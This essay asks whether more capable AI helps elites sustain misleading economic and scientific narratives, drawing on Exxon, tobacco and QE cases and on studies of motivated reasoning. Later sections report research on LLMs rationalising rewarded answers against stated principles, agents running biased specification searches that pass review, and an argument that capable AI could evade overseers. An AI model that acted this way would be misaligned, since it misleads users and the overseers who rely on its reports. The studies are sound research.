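# Whether more capable AI would help or hinder elites in sustaining misleading economic and scientific narratives

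## What a misleading narrative is and how elites have sustained them

A misleading narrative is an account of how some part of the world works that leads its audience to a conclusion the available evidence does not support. Tobacco companies worked for decades to convince the public that nobody had proved cigarettes harmful, and oil companies told people that scientists did not yet know whether burning fossil fuels warmed the planet. Such accounts last because people pay for studies, write advertisements and answer critics to sustain them. Much of that work is analysis, writing and argument, and AI systems do a growing share of all three. The scientists, journalists and litigants who expose misleading accounts can use the same systems, so which side gains more is unclear.

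The groups with the means to sustain a narrative are mostly elites, meaning groups with far more than average control over money, institutions or information, such as large firms, governments and AI developers. The term is neutral. Elites often act for a concentrated interest, which is a small group that gains much from a policy or belief while many other people each lose a little. Suppose a rule moves $100 million a year from 100 million households to ten firms. Each firm gains $10 million and has good reason to hire economists and lobbyists to defend the rule, while each household loses $1 and has no reason to read a page about it. This difference explains why the firms put in so much more effort than the households, but it doesn't show that anyone has said anything false.

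### Lying, emphasis and error

A liar asserts what he believes to be untrue. Selective emphasis means presenting facts that point one way and leaving out the rest, and it is called paltering when every statement is true. In sincere error, the speaker believes the account himself, often because he has scrutinized unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence (motivated reasoning). All three can leave an audience with the same false impression, so the definition above does not depend on what the speaker believes.

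An Australian case shows how the categories can overlap. In 1995 newspapers attacked a government study of what climate targets would cost, and officials objected most to the claim that the coal industry had paid for it. According to Drilled, a climate news outlet that obtained the files from the national archives, the head of the agency responsible assured his minister that the industry had not funded the study. In the same document he conceded that industry groups had helped pay for the study's economic model, and he gave an incomplete list of contributors. An ombudsman reported in 1998 that the Australian Coal Association had been the model's first funder and that Exxon, Mobil and Texaco had joined later. The official denial was therefore accurate but not very informative, and the newspapers, though wrong about the study itself, were about half right in substance because the industry had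 helped pay for the model.

It is also easier to show that a narrative misleads than to show that somebody lied. Comparing the narrative with the evidence of its time is enough, while proving a lie requires showing what the speaker believed when he spoke, which usually takes internal documents or a confession.

Suspicion of elites isn't enough to identify a misleading narrative, because the elite consensus is often right and many accusations of elite deceit are false. Climate science provides an example of both. In 1997 Lee Raymond, the chief executive of Exxon and himself a member of the elite, said that some of the people now prophesying doom from warming had predicted a new ice age in the 1970s. His remark gave people a reason to distrust the experts, but it misrepresented their record. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) cites an earlier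 survey which found that only about 14% of the peer-reviewed literature between 1965 and 1977 anticipated cooling. Most of the scientists had correctly expected warming.

### Four cases, from the clearest to the most doubtful

The same three researchers provide the best-documented case of an organisation telling the public something different from what it knew. They reviewed 32 internal Exxon and ExxonMobil documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by the company's scientists, and found 16 distinct projections of global temperature made between 1977 and 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of them, usually with academic partners. The researchers digitised the graphs and compared each projection with the temperatures later observed, up to 2019.

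They made the comparison in two ways. The simpler one takes degrees of warming per decade. The other corrects for the fact that a forecaster in 1982 could get the physics right and still guess future emissions wrong. It divides the change in temperature (ΔT) by the change in radiative forcing (ΔF, the extra energy that human activity traps), and scales the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

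iTCR = F₂ₓ × ΔT / ΔF, with F₂ₓ = 3.7 watts per square metre.

A projection counted as accurate if the 95% confidence interval for its difference from the observed value included zero. Ten of the 16 projections passed on the simple measure and 12 on the corrected one. Counting each graph or table once, instead of each scenario, gives ten of 12 on the simple measure and nine of 12 on the corrected one. The published range of 63 to 83% comes from these counts. The company's scientists projected an average of 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C in 18 academic and government projections. They averaged 67% on a skill score, and the outside scientists averaged 69%, where 100% is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming no warming.

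Meanwhile, a 1988 internal memo set out the company's public position, which was to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 1999 Raymond said climate projections were based on unproven models or sheer speculation. His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that the models were not good enough to distinguish the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide from those of 450. Exxon had projected in 1982 that the difference would be 1.3°C. Its scientists had reported an uncertainty of about 21% either way, close to the 16% reported by independent academics, and their range ruled out zero human-caused warming.

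The source calls for some caution because two of its three authors have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and have backed divestment campaigns. Supran and colleagues also list the Rockefeller Family Fund among their funders. But ExxonMobil supplied part of the archive, and anyone can redo the comparison. A better objection is that the company published some of this work in journals, so it did not hide the science from scientists. The projections also don't establish what Raymond or Tillerson privately believed. They do establish that managers had received the forecasts, including in a 1982 briefing that was marked proprietary and circulated widely among them, and that the company's public statements contradicted those forecasts.

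The lesson for AI is that better analysis inside an organisation need not make its public account more honest, because different people, with different aims, decide what to find out and what to say. Exxon misled the public despite having excellent analysis. Good forecasts can even help someone who wants delay. Exxon's scientists estimated that human-caused warming would become detectable around the year 2000, give or take five years. A firm that wanted to delay action could also use that date to estimate how long it could plausibly plead ignorance. Supran and colleagues do not claim that anyone at Exxon used the estimate this way, but the company was still pleading ignorance in 2004.

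The oil industry paid outside consultants for findings on the cost of climate policy. *Weaponizing economics* (Franta, 2021) traces two decades of reports by the consulting firm Charles River Associates, many of them for the American Petroleum Institute, the main trade association of the US oil industry. The first, in 1991, estimated that cutting emissions by 20% would require a carbon tax of $200 a ton and lower national product by 1.7% by 2020. In 1998 the firm's economists estimated that the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty to bind rich countries to emissions cuts, would cost the United States $100 billion a year, ten times the Clinton administration's figure.

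The economists did not need to invent any data to get such high cost estimates. For a 1997 report, they started with a forecast that emissions in developed countries would grow by about 60% by 2030, and compared it with paths that brought emissions down to 1990 levels, or 10% below them, by 2010. The difference between the forecast and each path was the amount to cut each year. They assumed that the cuts would come mainly from using less energy, and calculated how far energy prices would have to rise before people used that much less. That gave a carbon price of $200 to $350 a ton in 2010, rising to $430 to $580 in 2030. They assumed that clean energy would always cost six times as much as fossil fuel, or four times as much in the optimistic variant. They also assumed that the unregulated economy was already performing at its best, so any limit on emissions had to cost something. They left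 out the benefits of avoiding climate change.

Paul Bernstein, one of the economists, later told Franta that he still thought the cost analyses were sound but regretted that he could not tell the whole story. He also thought the Institute knew in advance what sort of answer the models would give. The selective emphasis was built into the method, and Bernstein was sincere about the part he analysed. The 1991 report disclosed who had paid for it, and the concealment came later. When the Institute's executive vice president cited the report in *The New York Times*, he described the firm simply as an economics research organisation, and in 2009 a member of Congress called the firm independent.

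Two things count against reading too much into this history. Bernstein points out that other modelling groups, among them a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did similar work. Franta replies that fossil fuel companies fund that programme too, which is true but leaves open whether money shaped the convention or merely liked it. And when Franta credits the reports with a key role in defeating climate bills, his evidence is that legislators quoted them, often, before the bills failed. Quotation proves use. It can't tell us how the votes would have gone without the reports. (Franta has also worked as a consulting expert in climate litigation.)

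In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) examined a whole literature rather than one firm's reports. They tested whether the conclusions of review articles published from 1980 onwards were associated with features such as the article's quality and its authors' affiliations. Ties to the tobacco industry were associated with concluding that passive smoking is harmless, but the quality of the article was not. Officials and reporters read reviews in place of the studies, so reviews have more influence than their number suggests. The reviewers drew on much the same published research, so their conclusions differed largely because they interpreted it differently.

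This correlation doesn't show which way the influence ran. Companies may have changed their reviewers' minds, or they may have found reviewers who already doubted the harm and paid them to write. The second is cheaper and leaves everyone with a clear conscience. A 1978 handbook for regulated industries, which Franta quotes, recommended hiring a field's leading experts subtly enough that they would not notice they had lost their objectivity.

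Central banks present a milder form of the same puzzle. After the 2008 financial crisis, many of them bought bonds on a huge scale to stimulate the economy, a policy called quantitative easing (QE), and their own economists then studied whether it had worked. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková et al., 2021) compared 54 studies of QE's effects in the United States, Britain and the euro area. On average, the studies estimated that purchases worth 1% of GDP raised output by 0.24% at the peak. After adjusting for country and for the number and experience of authors, the estimated effect was 0.15 percentage points larger in papers written entirely by central bank staff than in papers with no central bank authors, a gap of about two thirds of the average effect. Every central bank paper reported a statistically significant effect on output, compared with half of the academic papers.

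Some evidence suggests that central banks influenced their economists' findings on quantitative easing (QE). Among central bank economists whose job titles later changed, reporting an effect on output one standard deviation larger was associated with about half a rank of promotion. Of 24 central banks that answered a survey, 38% said that management always reviews research before release. At the German Bundesbank, whose leaders disliked QE, researchers found smaller effects on output than academics did.

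None of this evidence is strong. The Bundesbank result rests on two papers, and the career result is no longer statistically significant when the sample includes economists whose titles did not change. Fabo and colleagues also offer an innocent explanation, though they have no direct evidence for or against it. People who believe that policy works may choose to work at policy institutions while sceptics stay in universities, and each group may then favour evidence for what it already believed and hear agreement from colleagues. In that case, nobody is changing results to please a boss. Academics are not a neutral benchmark either, because journals prefer positive findings and so reward academics for reporting an effect.

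Even the size of the gap is in dispute. Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, reran the analysis with methods that give less weight to extreme values. The gap shrank to less than half its original size, and they could no longer rule out a gap of zero. Weale had his own interest in the question, as a former member of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee who had himself estimated the effects of QE. A rejoinder, *Fifty Shades of QE: Robust Evidence*, argues that there is no reason to discount the extreme values, since most come from influential central bank papers in respectable journals. Both points seem fair, and together they mean that much of the result depends on a handful of papers. QE may not be a misleading narrative at all, since the academics too found, on average, that it raised output. The European Central Bank published the original paper in its own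 working paper series.

### What it takes to keep a narrative alive

Taken together, the cases break the job into steps, and AI could help or hinder at each one.

1. **Produce findings.** Somebody has to supply numbers that point the right way. Charles River Associates did it through assumptions. Another method is to run many defensible analyses and report the one with the wanted result (specification search).
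2. **Explain them.** Facts that everyone accepts still need an interpretation. In 2005 Raymond attributed changes in climate to sunspots and the wobble of the Earth.
3. **Persuade people.** In 1997 industry groups put $13 million into a campaign against a climate treaty, and Mobil bought space in *The New York Times* to promote the Charles River figures.
4. **Control sources.** The audience should meet the account in places it trusts, and meet rival accounts seldom. Leaving out who paid for a study serves this purpose. So does the power to approve or block research before release, whatever else that power is for.
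5. **Survive checks.** At a press conference in 1993 someone asked the lead author of an industry study whether it was independent and scientific or made to suit the client. "It was certainly the first," he said. The details of the firm's models stayed proprietary, so outsiders could not easily rerun them. By 2013 a senator was telling Congress that to his knowledge nobody had challenged the firm, although critics had done so in 2005.
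6. **Keep the consent that makes the effort worthwhile.** The oil industry paid for all this because senators had votes and senators had voters. An elite that needed nobody's agreement would have no reason to spend money on a story.

A narrative can fail at any of these points. Exxon's lasted for decades but weakened in 2015, when journalists obtained the internal documents. A leaked draft undermined the Australian study.

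Drilled calls economic models of this kind an ancestor of today's language models, and quotes a researcher who says that both reduce a complicated world to easy answers. One difference is that an economist with the owner's permission can open a cost model and find the line that makes clean energy six times as expensive as oil, whereas a language model contains no such line.

A language model is a program that developers train to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, until it can write fluently on almost any subject. This training gives it a great deal of information but no consistent way of answering. In post-training, developers adjust the model towards the answers they prefer, including how it handles disputed questions and what it declines to discuss. A system prompt adds standing instructions, which the developer or a business building on the model writes before the user's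 first message and which the user often cannot see. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps with tools such as code and search, so it can download a dataset, run a regression, check the result and try another. Almost anyone with a subscription can use one.

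## How better reasoning can protect a false belief

Cheap, skilled analysis ought to make false beliefs harder to keep, because it lets more people check claims that once needed a specialist. But there is an argument for expecting less than that. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The ability to reason serves whatever goal the reasoner has, or whatever goal an employer sets.
2. Defending a particular belief can be such a goal.
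3. So more reasoning ability improves the defence of beliefs, including false ones, as well as their correction.

For example, a lawyer who is good at finding weak points in false accusations is also good at finding them in true ones.

The conclusion is only that both activities improve, which leaves open which one improves more. If better tools help critics more than propagandists, the public ends up better informed even though every propagandist has become more skilful. The outcome depends on things the premises don't cover, such as who spends more and whether the audience can tell a good argument from a bad one. The first premise is also open to doubt, because a strong enough reasoner might move towards the truth whatever goal it started with. Psychologists have tested a version of the argument on people, and computer scientists have begun to test it on language models.

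### Numerate partisans

The best-known evidence for the argument comes from Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and the habit of using it, and then asked each of them to interpret a small table of invented results. In one version the table showed what happened to crime in cities that had banned concealed handguns and in cities that had not:

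| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 75% of the cities with a ban (223 out of 298) and in 84% of those without (107 out of 128), so cities with a ban did better. The researchers chose the numbers so that both of the usual shortcuts would make the ban look harmful. One is to notice that crime rose in most of the cities with a ban, and the other is to compare 223 with 107 without accounting for the different sizes of the groups. For other participants they swapped the column headings, which made the same numbers count against the ban, and for the rest they relabelled the table as a trial of a skin cream.

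Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. When the table was about skin cream, numerate people did better whatever their politics. When it was about guns, they did better mainly if the correct answer fitted their politics. Among highly numerate people, those whose politics fitted the correct answer were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics conflicted with it. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16.

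Kahan and colleagues explain this by selective effort. A numerate person who likes the answer he sees at first glance stops there. If he dislikes it, he does the arithmetic and discovers that it was wrong.

In this experiment, numeracy made people much more accurate when the truth was welcome and had no clear effect when it wasn't. A made-up example shows how people can become more accurate and more divided at the same time. Suppose a supporter and an opponent of gun bans read the same 100 studies, of which half show that bans work and half show that they fail. At first glance both misread the same 30 studies, 15 of each kind, so they are each wrong 30 times and never disagree. Then both learn to do the arithmetic, but they do it only when their first reading of a study disappoints them. The supporter corrects the 15 studies he had misread as showing failure and keeps the 15 he had misread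 as showing success. The opponent does the reverse. Each is now wrong only 15 times, but all of his errors favour his own side, and they disagree about 30 studies.

Kahan and colleagues think such behaviour makes sense for the individual. One voter's opinion about gun bans has almost no effect on crime, so being wrong does him no harm, while disagreeing with his friends could harm him a lot. They add that few factual questions become badges of group membership, and that Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics work. A question can become a badge by accident or by design. An elite that did this deliberately would gain many capable defenders without having to pay them, although the experiment did not test this.

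### Attempts to repeat the result

Other researchers have mostly failed to find the same pattern. Persson and colleagues tested 3,000 people for *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) and found no general tendency for numeracy to widen the political gap. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), Maguire and colleagues showed 1,114 people tables about masks, vaccines and other pandemic topics, and Democrats and Republicans read them equally well.

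Kahan and his co-authors responded to early failures to replicate their result by saying that the samples were small and did not represent typical Americans. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, therefore used a representative panel of 2,355 Americans, which one of the original authors had confirmed was suitable. They kept the numbers from the original table and divided the participants among five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their political identity, but numeracy improved accuracy by the same amount whether it suited them or not. On gun control, the original topic, the less numerate half showed a clear political bias, while the more numerate half showed almost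 none. The theory predicts the opposite, though the difference between the halves could have been due to chance.

A further study suggests why results vary. In *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, Yu and Opfer (2024) gave the task to 1,000 people recruited online. Numerate people's advantage did not depend on political identity in the predicted way, but it was larger when the data agreed with what they already thought. This was true even for the skin cream, which has no political side. Perhaps people protect their existing opinions more than their party. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis, and participants overall did no better than chance.

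Yu and Opfer also redrew the table as two bars of equal length, each divided to show the shares of good and bad outcomes. Accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, and the improvement did not depend on whether the data suited the reader. The bars made the comparison easy for everyone, including people who would have been satisfied with the wrong answer. An AI system that checked every table by default might have a similar effect. But if people consult it only when they dislike a result, they will behave like the numerate partisans in Kahan's experiment, with much less effort.

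Researchers also dispute whether experiments of this type measure motives at all. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise designs that give people identical methods with opposite political results, because switching the result changes both the reader's motive and how well the result fits what he already believes. A doctor who has read forty good trials of a drug should be suspicious of a forty-first that contradicts them, even if she doesn't care which is right. Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the two influences by measuring prior beliefs and adjusting for them. Political identity still made a difference of about 8 points, so something like motivated reasoning still seems to affect people's judgments, at least in their data.

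David Rand, who co-wrote both the critique and the large replication, has since cited experiments in which chatbots changed voters' minds, chiefly by offering facts and evidence. He told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by Vanguard in December 2025, that such results contradict the prevailing view that partisans ignore facts that conflict with their commitments. The results do count against a strong version of that view. But an audience that responds to evidence gives an advantage to whoever supplies it, because selected facts can mislead a fair-minded listener more easily than a stubborn one. The chatbots in those experiments argued for whichever candidate the researchers had assigned.

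Overall, studies of people support the premise that reasoners favour some conclusions over others, but give little support to the idea that skill makes this bias worse. In the best replication, more skilled participants were right more often and equally biased. That is mildly encouraging, but it is weak evidence about elites. The participants spent about ten minutes, without outside help, on a question that affected them very little. A trade association can hire people to spend months on a question, and those people need not share its motives. The oil industry, for example, used Bernstein's skill at modelling climate costs to pursue its own goal.

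### Models with a character or a reward

AI systems make it easier to separate ability from purpose in this way. A language model has no party or friends to lose, but users can give it a persona, a short instruction to act as if it held a certain belief or had a certain character. Developers can also train it by rewarding particular answers.

Personas can change how a model reasons as well as its tone. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) describes tests in which ChatGPT-3.5 answered reasoning questions while playing various people. When it played a physically disabled person, its scores were on average 33% lower than when it played an able-bodied one. Disability had nothing to do with the questions, so the model was reproducing a stereotype. This is an early result from a weak model, and it concerns lost accuracy rather than the defence of a belief.

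*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies from 2025. In the first, by Dash and colleagues, models given traits such as a political affiliation or gender showed biases resembling motivated reasoning. In the second, *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* by Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, the occupation and goal assigned to a model affected how it summarised legal material. *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models* (Yongsatianchot and Marsella, 2025) found only limited evidence of wishful thinking, the tendency to judge an outcome more likely because one wants it. In the first experiment, only two models showed it, and only when they played characters in stories about sport. On logical problems, the models showed it only after the researchers told them to be hopeful.

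Pate and colleagues tested ten models from five developers without giving them personas, using the materials from four political experiments that had involved 8,558 people. In one of the original experiments, telling some participants that they would later have to justify their party affiliation pushed them towards their party's position on an energy law. The researchers measured how closely each model's answers rose and fell with the human answers across experimental conditions, on a scale where 1 means identical ordering and 0 means no relation. The models' averages ranged from about −0.08 to 0.42, so none followed the human pattern closely.

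This finding has several limitations. Several models declined to answer so often that the researchers dropped them from some of the four comparisons, and they dropped one model from all four. Most of the ten models were small or old by the time the paper appeared. A model that does not share human biases may also have others, and Pate and colleagues cite evidence that most models lean to the political left. Still, the finding suggests that the cues that usually make people defensive don't reliably affect a model with no assigned role. A model without instructions is therefore probably a better judge of an uncomfortable claim than a committed partisan, but operators of AI systems routinely write instructions for them.

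Training can make a model favour a conclusion more strongly. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, on questions such as whether to take a modest payment now or a larger one later. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers with its reasoning, and a second system scored them. The researchers then trained the model towards the highest-scoring answer and away from the lowest. In one run, they rewarded it for recommending the immediate payment. They repeated the process for ten rounds.

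The researchers then gave the trained model written principles that required the opposite, such as favouring the larger, later payment. As training went on, the model followed the principles less and reinterpreted them more, concluding that each one supported the answer that training had rewarded. The same thing happened when the researchers reversed the reward and the principles, and when they rewarded a preference for risk or for safety. In a separate run, they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, and it once argued that a racist essay would benefit society because the anger it caused would raise awareness of racism.

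To measure motivated reasoning, Howe and Carroll had a more capable model rate each piece of reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers also rated 50 examples by hand, and 46 of those ratings were within one point of the model's. Motivated reasoning could also mislead other AI systems that were checking the model that produced it, especially small ones.

The prompt may have exaggerated the effect. In most tests, it asked the model to give the answer it thought correct before working through the principles, which invites justification after the fact. When the researchers just told the model to follow the principles, strained reasoning still usually increased, but less steadily. The model was also small, and apart from the harmful requests, the questions were about preferences such as patience and caution. A much larger model might not treat a factual question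 the same way.

Still, the situation in the experiment could easily arise in business. Howe and Carroll point out that developers often reward behaviour they did not intend and then try to correct it with written instructions. A bank, for example, might train an assistant by rewarding it for the number of loans it sells, then instruct it to put the customer's interests first. If the assistant behaved like the model in the experiment, it would go on recommending loans and would explain each one in terms of the customer's interests. Customers would get a misleading account of the loans even though nobody at the bank had asked for one, and a manager who read the explanations would find the right principles cited in every one.

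### Why a good predictor might resist falsehood

*Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities* makes a serious counterargument. The essay is part of the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superhuman AI. It opposes safety plans that depend on fooling an AI, but it applies equally to anyone who hopes to build a clever machine that believes a convenient falsehood.

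Suppose developers want an AI to believe that the Earth is flat. They could train it only on text by people who believe this, which might work with an immature system. But the shape of the Earth affects how ships disappear over the horizon, how long shadows are in different cities and the distances between places. To protect the false belief, the developers would have to keep the system away from all these subjects, or stop it from noticing when they conflict with what it believes. Noticing conflicts and tracing their causes is a large part of what makes a system good at prediction. Physicists began to doubt Newton's theory partly because of a tiny irregularity in the orbit of Mercury, and a flat Earth would produce far larger anomalies. So the more capable the system becomes, the more likely it is to find the error and correct it.

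The essay claims that developers could not reliably build a brilliant mind with one false belief using anything like today's methods, without claiming that such a mind is impossible. This is plausible for belief in a flat Earth. If it held for every false belief, the first premise of the argument for defence would fail for capable systems, because their reasoning would lead them towards the truth whatever their developers wanted.

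However, the argument is weaker when a belief has few connections to other things people know. Thousands of observations that anybody can make bear on the shape of the Earth, but very few bear on how central bank bond purchases affect output, and economists cannot rerun 2009 without the purchases. A forecast of what a carbon tax will cost in 30 years cannot be checked against the outcome until then. A capable system might be properly uncertain about such questions, but the available evidence would not settle them. The misleading economic narratives that elites have sustained mostly concern questions like these. Scientific narratives are more exposed to contrary evidence, as tobacco companies found when studies of smokers accumulated.

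Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, also doesn't require the speaker to believe anything false, so a good predictor can still do it. An AI system could accurately assess a policy's costs and benefits and still report only the costs.

### Knowing the truth and arguing against it

The flat-Earth example also conflates what a system says with what it believes. The developers in it train a system to *talk* about the Earth as flat, and the essay allows that an early system might then *believe* it. A system's beliefs are the picture of the world it uses to make predictions and plans, and training and instructions can shape what it says separately from that picture. Evidence from ships and shadows makes a belief in a flat Earth harder to sustain, but a system that knows the Earth is round can still write a flat-Earth pamphlet.

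Language models are well suited to such work because developers first train them to predict human writing, which includes false claims as well as true ones. A model must be able to continue a letter from a believer in the flat Earth as well as one from an astronomer. The training that gives it knowledge therefore also teaches it to state falsehoods skillfully. The chatbots in the election experiments illustrate that a model can argue for a claim without believing it, since they could argue for opposing candidates on instruction and could hardly have believed both cases.

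An accurate picture of the world can help someone defend a falsehood. An advocate who knows where her case is weak can avoid those points and prepare for the objections a well-informed critic will raise. A system that understands time zones can defend a flat Earth with an answer ready for a question about them, which might catch a sincere believer unprepared. Exxon's managers had the same advantage because they had accurate forecasts of warming.

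Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that the connections between facts also make lying harder, because a persistent questioner can follow the implications of a false statement until two answers conflict. This gives critics an advantage that grows with the number of questions they ask, but a more capable system can keep a larger false story consistent. Paltering, which misleads with true statements, mostly avoids the problem because true statements do not contradict one another. A questioner has to work out what is missing, which is harder than catching a contradiction.

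The essay also argues that AI systems good at finding truths will be good at finding ways around obstacles, including human overseers, so owners may not be able to hold a very capable system to the goals they chose. If so, an elite could not count on such a system to keep defending its story. But a system that escaped its owner's control could still deceive everyone else, so the public could not rely on it to tell the truth.

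The argument about connected facts has more force against sincere error inside an organisation. Some people who sustained earlier narratives believed them, and their belief may have lasted because checking it was slow or expensive. An executive with a capable adviser that gives straight answers can find out in an afternoon whether the evidence supports the company's position. If he asks, he can correct the position or keep defending it, but he can no longer be innocently mistaken. He can also avoid finding out by telling the system what to conclude and asking only for reasons to support it.

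## Choosing the analysis that gives the wanted result

People can find statistical support for a narrative without inventing data, because most datasets allow many reasonable analyses that give different answers. Specification search means reporting only an analysis that gives the wanted answer. Researchers also call it p-hacking when the aim is a statistically significant result. Specification search is a form of paltering because it can mislead readers even when everything in the final report is true.

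### How the search works

Suppose a lobby group wants to show that immigration reduces public support for welfare spending, and it has survey answers from several dozen countries about six kinds of welfare. The group can measure immigration by the number of foreign-born people in a country (the stock) or by the number arriving each year (the flow). It might also choose among three sets of countries and four sets of other factors to adjust for, such as age and education. That makes 6 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 144 analyses, and a competent researcher could defend most of them. The group runs them all, picks the one with the strongest negative effect, and writes a paper that presents it as the only analysis considered. Anyone who reruns the paper's code will get the same result and see no sign of the other 143 analyses.

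Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. So when there is nothing to find, a single analysis has a 5% chance of a false finding. With ten independent analyses, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 100, it is over 99%. Half of these findings would point the wrong way for the lobby group. If the group counts only negative effects, each analysis has a 2.5% chance of producing a false finding it can use, and the chance of at least one is 22% after ten analyses and 92% after 100.

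The true figures are lower, because analyses of one dataset use mostly the same people and the same answers. The chance of a false finding from 100 analyses would stay at 5% if they always agreed, and would be 40% if they varied only as much as ten independent ones.

Searching through possible analyses can also hide a real effect. A firm accused of causing harm wants a statistically insignificant result, which is often easier to find than a significant one because a small sample or a crude measure will obscure most real effects.

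None of this is new, but it used to take skilled labour. An AI agent can now write the code for each analysis, read the output and think of a respectable reason for trying another.

### Opposite findings from the same data

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether giving an agent a belief is enough to bias its analysis. They chose four questions on which human researchers disagree: how immigration affects public support for welfare, whether coffee is good or bad for people, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria influences body mass index. For each question they wrote two opposed personas. On immigration and coffee, one persona expected a good effect and the other a bad one. On social media and gut bacteria, one believed in an effect and the other doubted it. Each persona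 was a short paragraph that ended with an instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and none told the agent to reach a particular result.

The agents ran on Claude Code, a coding tool from the AI company Anthropic. In each of ten rounds, an agent designed and fitted ten statistical models, looked at the results and planned the next ten. It then picked one of its 100 models as its main finding. With 20 agents for each persona, the experiment produced 160 reports.

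On the immigration question, the agents can be compared with 42 human research teams that had already analysed the same international survey and whose views on immigration were on record. Each team estimated how much support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The average estimates of the pro-immigration and anti-immigration teams differed by 2.8 percentage points. The corresponding gap for the agents was 2.0 points in the same direction, or 72% of the human gap (calculated from unrounded figures). On the other three questions, the agents' findings also leaned towards the beliefs they had been given.

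Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which broke any link with attitudes to welfare. The opposed agents still reached opposite conclusions, 0.8 points apart. The shuffled data contained no real effect, so this gap must have come from the agents' choices.

The agents exaggerated the certainty of effects even more than their size. A Z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values beyond about 2 in either direction count as statistically significant. The two sides' average Z-statistics differed by 0.6 among the human teams and by 5.7 among the agents. This matters for publicity because "scientists find a significant effect" makes a better headline than a small coefficient.

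A full run of 100 models took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. At that price the lobby group could buy 100 runs, or 10,000 models, for $168.

The records of each run show how the bias arose. In the first round, agents with opposed personas had almost identical average results. The gap widened each round as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next. In one example, two agents found a similar weak negative link between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence for its view, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that other differences between countries were responsible and planned to adjust for them. Either response would be reasonable from a human researcher. Kahan and colleagues proposed this pattern for numerate partisans, who check an answer more carefully when they dislike it.

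Over many rounds, this led the agents to prefer different methods. Models based on the stock of immigrants mostly gave negative results, while models based on the flow tended to give positive ones, and the pro-immigration agents used flows more and stocks less than their opponents did. In addition to this bias in exploration, the agents showed bias in selection when they chose a main finding at the end that favoured their persona more than the average of their last ten models did. Both biases contributed substantially to the final gap on all four questions.

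### What the reviewers could see

Miao and colleagues had a different AI system review every report for major errors in method. It passed 137 of the 160 (86%), and the pass rate did not differ significantly between the two sides of any question. The gaps above are calculated only from reports that passed. People with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields then judged 40 of the reports, three reviewers to each. At least two of the three passed 31 of them (78%).

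These pass rates don't measure the agents' unaided work, because another agent checked each report before the review and repaired its statistical inference where necessary. The human reviewers also agreed with one another only modestly, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A pass therefore means roughly that two out of three experts would accept the report, which is perhaps close to what it means at a journal.

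The reviewers saw a summary of one analysis, about as detailed as a published paper, and had to decide whether a competent researcher could defend it. Usually one could. They had no way to know that the agent had rejected 99 other analyses, so better reviewers would not have solved the problem.

### Why belief mattered less in other experiments

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) found that a stated belief had a much smaller effect. They ran 4,946 analyses with four language models on three datasets, testing whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, whether AI tools slow programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news hold political opinions that fit their ideology more closely. They gave each agent one of five personas. The first was neutral, the second described the hypothesis as implausible, and the third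 described it as plausible. The fourth told the agent to stay within normal practice but look for analyses that supported the hypothesis, and the fifth openly encouraged p-hacking.

Agents given the most eager persona declared the hypothesis supported more often than agents given the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on television news and 66 points on AI tools. Nearly all of this difference came from the two personas with instructions to search. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible changed the results only modestly.

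The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain this. Bertran and colleagues let each agent decide how many analyses to run. Miao and colleagues required every agent to fit 100 models, vary them along seven dimensions and then choose one, so their agents had to do most of a specification search whatever view they were assigned. Their personas also held strong views about policy, and the instructions restated the agent's perspective at the start of every round. The personas used by Bertran and colleagues only described one hypothesis as likely or unlikely. The teams also measured different outcomes. One compared the size of estimates, and the other counted verdicts of "supported", which can stay the same when an estimate changes.

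Bertran and colleagues also specified in advance exactly which quantity each agent should estimate, which left the agents less freedom. This difference probably matters less than it seems, because the gap between personas persisted when Miao and colleagues did the same in a further test.

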